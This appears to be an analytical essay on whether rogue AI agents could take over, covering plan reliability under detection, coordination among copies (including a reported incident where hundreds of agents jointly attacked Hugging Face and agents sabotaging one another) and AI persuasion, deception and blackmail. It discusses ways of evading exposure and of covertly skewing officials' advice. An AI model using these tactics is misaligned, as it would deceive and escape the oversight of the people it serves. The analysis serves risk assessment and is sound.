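Wargames pit a model against opponents trying to defeat it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model surrendered.

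The models clearly reasoned about what the other side believed, which is evidence of strategic thinking. But they used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, so the games are poor evidence that their strategies were good. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and far more aggressive when there was a deadline, so its behaviour in a short game may be a poor guide to what it would do over a year.

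*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven powers negotiate in private and then move at once. When Alex Duffy of the media company Every had language models play it against one another in 2025, OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by making alliances and then betraying its partners. Betrayal is less risky in a game that will soon be over than in a world where the victims can warn others and retaliate for years.

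*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the largest study of negotiation, covers even shorter contests. Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents following instructions from competition entrants. Warm agents generally got better results, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. However, people wrote the instructions, and each negotiation was a single bargain rather than part of a campaign.

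These studies show that models can bargain, bluff and anticipate a rival's move, but all of them used fixed rules and a known list of opponents. A rogue agent's opponents could bring in new allies, invent new countermeasures or pretend not to have noticed it.

### Forecasting as well as the experts

AI systems have improved even faster at forecasting. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

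A planner that can forecast this well has an advantage, because choosing between courses of action depends on predicting their likely results. But the contests ask about events that the forecaster can't influence, such as an election or a price. A planner has to predict how people would respond to its own actions, including actions it may never take. Nobody tries to make the answer to a Metaculus question surprising, but a planner's opponents will try to be unpredictable once they know it is there.

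### A plan with twenty steps

Long plans can easily fail even when an agent is good at every step. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time, regardless of how the others went. The whole plan succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

Retries make the plan much more likely to succeed. If the agent can try each step twice, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens 1% of the time. The plan then succeeds 82% of the time, or 98% with three tries per step. Coding agents benefit from this constantly. When a program fails, they read the error message and fix the mistake, losing only a little time.

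An agent that faces opposition cannot retry every failure, because some failures expose it. A company that detects a break-in will change its passwords, look for other intruders and perhaps call the police. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and e the chance that a failed attempt exposes the agent and ends the plan. If the agent keeps trying until one or the other happens, its chance of getting through a step is:

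p / (p + (1 − p)e)

With p at 90% and 20 steps, the result depends heavily on e:

| Chance that a failure exposes the agent | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 100% | 12% |

Exposure may make the rest of a plan harder without ending it. Suppose the agent gets only one try at each of 20 steps, people discover the plan halfway through, and their response cuts the chance of success at each later step to 70%. The chance that every step succeeds is then about 1%. An agent that recovers well could do better by retreating, waiting until people lose interest, and finding a route that avoids the blocked step.

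The 12% figure is not very reassuring, because it depends so strongly on the agent's skill. An agent that succeeded at each step 99% of the time would complete the plan 82% of the time without any retries. On the other hand, capable opponents look for the step that is easiest to block and concentrate on it, rather than making every step slightly harder, so an agent with an excellent average success rate could still fail.

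### Gaining power without a grand plan

One might object that an AI takeover would not need a plan. Many agents could each take whatever opportunity came up, such as a badly guarded server, a profitable contract or an official who wanted a favour. No step would depend on the success of a long series of earlier ones, and one agent's failure would not stop the rest. After some years these agents might hold a great deal of power that none of them had set out to get.

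The English East India Company's power grew this way. It was chartered in 1600 to trade, and spent most of its first 150 years running trading posts. By the 1850s it ruled much of India, which nobody had planned in 1600. But its officers planned individual campaigns very carefully, and they had an army, local allies, government support and opponents who were often at war with one another. Opportunism worked because the company could plan well enough over months to win and hold each new territory.

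Rogue agents would find it harder to hold what they gained. If 1,000 agents each had a 1% chance per year of gaining some valuable foothold, they would gain about ten a year between them. If people discovered and removed a fifth of the footholds each year, the total would level off at about 50. If people removed only 1% a year, the total would rise for much longer and level off at about 1,000. Piecemeal gains add up to a lot only if people are slow to reverse them, which is most likely where each gain is small and nobody is tracking the total.

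The objection is much stronger for passive loss of control, which doesn't require the AI to strategize. People who lawfully hand power to an AI have little reason to take it back as long as the results are good. A rogue agent, by contrast, has no legal right to anything it holds, so once somebody finds its assets, a court can order the bank or landlord holding them to hand them over.

Even agents that gained a lot of control unnoticed would eventually face a response. Once people realised how much they had lost, they could pass emergency laws, disconnect systems and seize property all at once. To make their gains permanent, the agents would have to anticipate this and defend many footholds at the same time. If each agent defended only its own footholds, people could retake them one by one.

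## Coordination among copies

Rogue agents would have to act together to defend many footholds at once. Copies of one model would not necessarily do so, because even with identical weights they can know different things, follow different instructions and get in each other's way.

### What identical copies share

Copies of a model have the same skills, habits and blind spots because these come from the weights. But each copy knows only what its weights contain and what it has read since it started. If one copy learns that police have seized a server, the others don't know until they read about it too. Copies can also have different instructions. And models usually pick each word partly at random, so two copies that read the same text may answer differently.

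Copies behave much more alike than people do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game together, and 18 of them gave their branches of the code the same name. In a fiction workshop where the researchers suggested no subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Because copies are alike, they can sometimes coordinate without communicating. In a simulated market, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny without the channel, by watching a public list.

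Being identical helps copies less when they need to do different things. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes games in which researchers told models that the other player was an identical copy. When the game rewarded matching answers, this information led the models to look much more often for an answer that both players would find obvious, and less often to just guess what the other would pick. When the game rewarded different answers, the information hardly changed their reasoning. Rogue copies would often need to act differently from one another, because a thousand copies attacking the same server would achieve little more than one and be far easier to notice.

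### What coordination requires

Coordination involves at least four things:

- **Communicating.** The copies need a channel that reaches the others and that people neither block nor read.
- **Dividing labour.** Some process has to settle which copy does what, and the copies have to accept the result.
- **Trusting one another.** A copy has to tell a real message from one that an investigator has forged, and an accurate report from a mistaken one.
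- **Holding to a common goal.** The copies must still want the same outcome after months of different experiences.

Agents that communicate well may still be bad at dividing labour. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents that had three hours to build a civilization in the video game. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to treat one block of wheat. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found a related problem in a guessing game for groups of ten, where each agent's feedback depended on the others' guesses. Some models detected that the group's guesses were swinging back and forth but couldn't determine which agents should adjust.

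Copies that are willing to cooperate can still fail to coordinate. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, several older models cooperated readily in games where each player could gain by betraying the other. They did worse in games where both players wanted to make the same choice but preferred different ones.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of agents coordinating without permission is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the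 tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would find them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report did not include this figure, but the company confirmed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

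The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face locked out the last agent.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents claimed tasks, asked others to hold off and vetoed proposals. One asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The system was far from reliable, though. A different agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied.

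After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, which lets readers check that a message comes from whoever first claimed the name. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that adopted the scheme and 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents also risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to learn how the automated scorer worked, sometimes under pressure from other agents. As its budget ran down, the agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator, so the project did not depend on the agent that began it.

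The agents' records were too long for people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to analyse them. They warn that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

### A test score and a careless company

The agents were trying to score well on a test rather than gain power, and OpenAI describes their actions as a by-product of that effort. The outside reviewers had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found that 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 in helping their peers. The agents also did not try to leave OpenAI's computers for good. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that their weights kept running there throughout.

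Many observers blame people for the incident. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that switching off safeguards is a human decision, Governance Intelligence reported. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in July that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had doubted that capable AI would necessarily escape human control, now accept that companies' basic precautions are weaker than they expected. According to The Indian Express, they still see little evidence that agents have lasting goals of their own, and they want companies held responsible for what their agents do.

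OpenAI's account supports much of this. On June 27, its staff traced an alert to agents already using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to unapproved channels. Misra, the Columbia computer scientist, similarly says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it.

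Negligence explains why the agents could get out and probably why they thought of contacting one another. The coordination was still real, because nobody at OpenAI designed the division of labour, the vetoes or the signatures. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, calls the episode a significant loss of control even though the agents were only trying to do well in an exam.

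For a rogue population, the more important limitation is that the agents had similar tasks, ran at the same time and used computers that OpenAI paid for, all without having to arrange it. Early on July 12, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

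### Three copies with different orders

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on what copies do when their tasks conflict. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and each model completed 120 runs.

All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out by force or never settled.

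So copies with identical weights did not share a common aim when their instructions differed. They even fell into a simple misunderstanding, although each could have inferred the others' situation by considering what it would do in their place. Newer models were better at this, but not simply because they were more capable. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked their rivals out first and made peace afterwards.

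In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide, an option rogue agents would not have. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the copies settled the dispute themselves with a contest over whose version performed best. The agent using the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Copies with different goals can thus reach a bargain without human help, at least when little is at stake.

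### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Anthropic also tested whether agents with the same task achieve more when they work together. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were genuine and new. For comparison, other agents each searched an assigned part of the code alone.

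| Mythos Preview agents | Flaws found | Tokens produced | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working together | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Working separately | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, and the separate agents had to search within the core code. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when it counts only flaws in the core code. The group's main advantage may have been that it could search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Less capable agents benefited much less from working as a group, since a group using Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

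Searching for flaws is easy to divide, because one agent's failure doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic tested a harder case by giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. The games were bad, whether the agents organised themselves, had set roles or reported to a chief executive. Agents using older models kept making conflicting changes and then abandoning them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by not editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

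A takeover would probably be more like building the game than searching for flaws, because one group of agents could disrupt another's work. For example, agents that broke into a bank too early could alert the guards at a data centre that other agents were about to enter.

### Karnofsky's argument

The strongest case for worrying about coordination concerns far larger numbers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set it out in 2022 on the blog Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The essay does not argue that AI would attack people. It asks whether an attack could succeed, and concludes that it could if four things were true:

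1. **Human-level ability.** AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. It need not be superintelligent.
2. **Very large numbers.** There are hundreds of millions of copies or more.
3. **A shared aim.** The copies coordinate to overpower humanity.
4. **A base beyond human reach.** They control at least one place where they can run servers, do research and build equipment without people shutting them down.

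The second premise rests on a calculation. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained an AI built around 2036 could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. This estimate rests on rough assumptions, not measurements of current models. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, so their population might keep growing.

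For the fourth premise, Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit people to rent property for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. If they already operated military equipment, they might use it to defend some territory. Governments might hesitate to attack such a base once it had enough weapons and human allies.

One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could defeat the rest. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs side with one another against people. The reply is logically sound, but it makes the third premise much harder to satisfy, because the coalition now has to include AIs that rival developers trained for different purposes, including those people are using for defence. Karnofsky openly assumes that the AIs would cooperate, and suggests only that they have many ways to coordinate, such as email.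 Email would let them communicate, but it wouldn't make them trust one another or agree on a goal.

### How a rogue population measures up

Karnofsky's argument fits AI inside companies better than a rogue population on scattered machines:

| Premise | Rogue population | AI that companies run |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level ability | In part, and less on cheap hardware | Largely, for work at a computer |
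| Very large numbers | No | Plausible |
| A shared aim | Plausible at first | Doubtful across rival developers |
| A base beyond human reach | Hiding places only | Not unless it deceives or overpowers the owners |

Even the best models have not shown that they can carry out a plan for months against capable opponents, and most machines that an escaped AI could occupy unnoticed can run only weaker models. The cost of computing power limits the number of copies, and so do people's efforts to remove them.

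Karnofsky also considers a world that has deliberately built few human-level AIs. There, a single escaped agent might multiply quickly by renting or hacking into computers that nobody was using for AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, compares this situation to dry tinder. The comparison seems to fit the best chips poorly at the end of 2026, because companies are already competing for them, but it could fit better if governments halted most AI work and left the hardware idle.

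A rogue population has an advantage on the third premise. If all its members descend from one agent, they start with the same instructions and the same weights, so they have more in common than the AIs of rival companies would. But it lacks a base. Scattered copies can rely on hiding, whereas a headquarters with servers and factories would need defense, power and repairs.

### Copies that drift apart

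Copies that start with a shared aim may not keep it. Suppose an agent splits into 100 cells that can't contact each other, and each adapts separately by rewriting its notes, retraining itself a little or switching to a newer model. If each cell has a 1% chance per week of changing so much that it would no longer join the original plan, about 59 would still be willing after a year and 21 after three.

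The 1% is invented, but there is evidence that what agents read can greatly change their behaviour. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who gave coding agents a faulty automated test and told them not to bypass it. When their shared records showed a colleague getting away with a shortcut, 94% of agents broke the rule, compared with 4% when the records contained only legitimate work. Models differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw such a shortcut. Two cells with the same weights could therefore behave very differently because their notes differed.

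Copies that have drifted apart might keep cooperating out of a sense of kinship, but this can't be relied on. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best overall by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. Telling each model how similar it was to its opponent had drastically different effects on cooperation from one model to the next.

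Copies may not need to be similar, however, if they want the same thing. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two kinds worked together because they had the same problem. Cells with different goals might also make a deal, as the Mythos 5 copies did, but their alliance would be less stable than one based on a shared goal. In Andon Labs' vending contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The temptation to break an agreement would be much greater with a share of the world at stake.

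Regular contact would reduce drift, because cells could compare their instructions and restore the original ones. But it would leave a trail from one cell to the next, so a rogue population would have to give up some secrecy to stay united.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies that do not drift can instead all make the same mistake. Within hours of setting up their message board, the OpenAI agents had found a shortcut that produced the correct answer to any of their tasks. They thought it was useless because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained the answer. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they had imagined.

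More copies would not have helped much, because their errors were not independent. If the errors of n copies have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, their average judgement is only as accurate as that of this many independent advisers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.1, the combined judgment of a million copies is about as reliable as that of ten independent advisers, or two if the correlation is 0.5. The copies can still do a million times as much work as one, but if they have misjudged how a government will react, they will all be working on a bad plan.

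Discussion does not reliably correct such errors. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the ones all four agents knew favoured the worse option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

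Defenders could exploit this uniformity, since a trap that fools one copy will probably fool many. Copies can also defeat themselves by all doing the same thing. When Anthropic had agents compete for a limited system without a way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs.

Uniformity among copies would help them keep a conspiracy secret. If 1,200 people planned a crime and each had an independent 1% chance of telling the police, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be about one in 170,000. In the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an AI search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some of those agents saw no easy way to reach anyone, so the silence was not purely due to disposition. Still, copies would share an inclination not to report.

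The same problem can affect investigators. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident, although agents running on that model had taken part in it. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. A monitor built on a different model would be less likely to share the blind spots of the agents it monitors.

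## Influence over people

Even if its copies coordinated perfectly, a rogue agent would need people to keep its hardware running, knowingly or not, until machines could replace them. The law does not let an AI own a building, sign a lease or sue a customer who refuses to pay, so the agent would also need someone who could legally do these things for it. It would need protection from police who could seize its servers and, if it grew large enough for politicians to notice, enough support among voters or officials to keep the government from acting against it.

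Andon Labs, the company behind the vending experiments, has shown how much an AI depends on people to run a business. In 2026 it gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and a credit card, and told it to make a profit. According to Moneywise, people had to sign the lease, and they still approve significant purchases. Luna chose the shop's two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. A rogue agent would have to find someone to provide the same money and legal backing, or pretend to be a person who had them.

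### Five forms of influence

| Form | What it requires | What a rogue agent could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions | Convincing arguments and an audience | Political cover |
| Paying for work | Money and a way to send it | Errands, repairs, the use of somebody's name |
| Deceiving | A false identity or story that survives checks | Accounts, jobs, access to systems |
| Coercing | A damaging secret or a credible threat | One person's compliance while the threat lasts |
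| Winning lasting loyalty from people in authority | Long-standing trust, or something they badly want | Protection and a say in how institutions act |

Paying and deceiving people matter most for survival. An agent that needs a server and a bank account only has to satisfy a few strangers for a short time, and they don't need to like the agent.

Disempowerment depends much more than survival does on lasting loyalty. To keep people from regaining power, an agent would need ministers, generals or company directors who kept acting for it after the public realised what was happening. Public opinion can help keep such people in office, but it can also turn against them. Coercion is unreliable because every victim has a reason to look for a way out. If an agent blackmailed 20 officials, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of going to the police, the chance that all of them stayed silent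 would be 36% after one year and 13% after two.

### Changing opinions

The largest experimental study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points. A month after one of the study's experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

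An agent confined to cheap hardware could probably persuade people almost as well as one with a data centre. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B rose from about six points to nine when a second model, trained to predict changes of opinion, selected its most persuasive replies. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B on imitation Android devices. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

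*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments that compared AI with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

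Speed seems to explain the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI wrote 294 words, with many factual claims, in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The 15 television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's study would need about 18 minutes to write 294 words, so an agent running on them would lose this advantage in a live conversation.

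When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a single conversation with AI can have a lasting effect, but a very small one.

Repeated conversations might do more. Suppose someone talks to an AI once a month, each conversation adds 12 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains by the next one. The effect would level off at 20 points just after each conversation and 8 points just before the next. Nobody has shown that the effects add up this way, but if they do, an AI that people consult every week has a large advantage over a stranger who contacts them once.

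### From agreeing to acting

Political cover requires people to act, and changing their minds may not be the best way to get them to. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. Participants who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

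This suggests that a rogue agent looking for political cover would do better to mobilise people who already sympathise with AI than to convert its opponents. But people who would sign a petition, which takes a minute and carries no risk, may not be willing to hide the agent's servers, which could mean prison. Even people who make a small sacrifice once may not do so again. Claude Opus 4.6 raised much more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

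All the participants in these studies had agreed to take part for pay. Outside a study, the main difficulty would be getting people's attention. AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation with the debaters' audience. By Zhou and Freeman's figures, two million hijacked devices could write enough text for some 70,000 such conversations an hour, though each reply would come slowly. Finding 70,000 strangers an hour who will discuss politics with an unknown account is much harder, especially on platforms that verify their users.

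### Paying for work

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of its job posts and found that software had submitted 99 of them. The median pay was $25 per worker. The site labelled nearly all the posters "human", including every one that used software, so workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. Some jobs involved fraud or impersonation.

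A person can also post jobs through software, so the study does not prove that any AI decided to hire someone. Little hiring seems to have taken place, since only 37 jobs were marked as completed and 35 of those had no worker recorded. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* describes how Reece Rogers, a writer for *Wired*, offered to work for $20 an hour, cut the price to $5 and still heard nothing. In another case, an agent supposedly hired a man in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, a Romanian news report, says that human operators supervised the whole job and that the man complained he was never paid.

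Andon Labs' experiments are better evidence that an AI can hire people. Its agents advertised jobs, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Managing the staff went less well. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna, the AI manager, warned one worker for months and recommended dismissal only after being reminded of its own rules. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

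An AI can pay people to cooperate for as long as its money lasts, which is enough for most of what a small agent needs. Ruling this way would be expensive. The hypothetical population of 10,000 copies, each saving ten cents an hour, would have about $8.8 million a year to spend if it stopped replacing lost copies. That would pay about 175 people $50,000 each, and a government could send more police than that to stop them.

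### Deceiving and coercing

AI agents already deceive people without being told to. Luna, an AI store manager, chose not to tell some job candidates that it was an AI because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. The OECD's incident record *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna lied about its own actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports that an agent did so during a UK government test.

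A lie told to a job candidate only has to be believed for a week or two, but an agent controlling an institution by deception would have to keep its story consistent for years while colleagues, auditors and journalists compared notes.

There is less evidence on coercion. Bengio and colleagues say that people already use AI for blackmail, but that systematic data on how often this happens is lacking. In simulations Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The simulations show that models can come up with blackmail and may attempt it, but they did not test whether a model could control an official who had lawyers, a security service and the option of resigning.

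### People who act for an AI persona

The closest thing to loyalty to an AI so far comes from ordinary users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, many users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o to keep it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts and found that 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified 6,262 posts as collective action, such as circulating petitions.

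The campaign had some success. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. But in early 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model anyway. Thousands of devoted users had delayed a decision without gaining any power over the people who made it. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the campaign.

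Other users have helped AI personas spread. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay about events in 2025, describes chatbot personas, most traceable to ChatGPT, that drew people into romantic or quasi-religious relationships and then into joint projects. Users published prompts designed to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. They also moved their own personas to other companies' models, often at the AI's suggestion. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of these personas began a joint project.

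These personas resemble text-copying agents that rely on volunteers to do the copying, so they need neither money nor hacking skills. The essay attributes much of the volunteers' motivation to an inflated sense of importance that the AI encouraged. Its cases come from people who posted publicly, so they do not show how common this is.

One lawsuit alleges a much more extreme case. According to *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026), Jonathan Gavalas came to believe that a persona of Google's Gemini was conscious and being held captive near Miami's airport. In September 2025 he went there armed with knives to intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* says the family alleges he was following the persona's commands to "liberate" it. Google replied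 that Gemini had told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

If the allegations are true, conversation alone led a vulnerable man to risk everything for an AI persona. That is far more influence than any experiment could ethically test. Yet the episode gave the AI nothing it could use, and there is no evidence that Gemini had a plan. An agent that sought out people in crisis might find some who would run dangerous errands, but few of them would command an army or run a central bank.

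### Why institutions may matter more than computers

Ngo doubted that replication was a convincing route to catastrophe and worried more about AI that subverts key human institutions. The case for this view is that an institution already has resources and people who follow its orders, which an agent would otherwise have to acquire for itself. Influence over a cloud company's security department, for example, could help an agent more than taking over another thousand servers, because it could determine whether anyone searches a million of them. An AI that controlled courts or armies could also block people's ways of regaining power.

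An AI that already advises officials or runs a company's systems starts much closer to this kind of power than an outlaw does:

| | Outlaw agent | Trusted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to decision-makers | Has to find and win over each one | They come to it for advice |
| Legal standing | Borrowed or forged | Acts in its employer's name |
| Computing power | Whatever it can earn or steal | The employer pays, often for the best models |
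| Response to suspicion | Police search for it and seize its assets | The employer investigates, retrains or replaces it |
| Main weakness | Anyone may lawfully remove it | Its owner can watch it and switch it off |

An AI that summarises a defence minister's papers every morning could leave out an inconvenient report, describe one supplier's risks more vividly than another's, or recommend a particular candidate for a senior post. Each choice would be easy to defend, and the minister would sign the orders. The AI could influence decisions this way without escaping, hiding or asking anyone to break the law. Members of the British Parliament already appear to use AI to help write speeches, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

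Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of excessive deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent messages it had written and later regretted them. Severe cases were rare. The most common severe kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076% of the total. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

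In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received higher approval than average. Users may therefore not complain when an AI adviser takes over their judgement. The study did not look at officials, though, and most of the worrying conversations were about personal matters such as relationships. It shows that some people defer to AI, but not whether a minister with a staff of experts would.

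The trusted AI's position has weaknesses too. Its employer can keep records of everything it writes and compare its advice with that of people or a rival model. If it pushes too hard for one outcome, the employer may quickly replace it with another product. These checks work best when someone has the time and knowledge to use them, and they weaken as the AI takes on more work than anyone can review. If one company's model advised many ministries, replacing it could be very disruptive.

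An AI's influence over people might also belong to whoever tampered with the AI. Bengio and colleagues describe the concern that a small group could insert hidden objectives into a capable model during development and so gain covert influence wherever it is used. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but disagree about whether security measures would prevent such tampering in practice.

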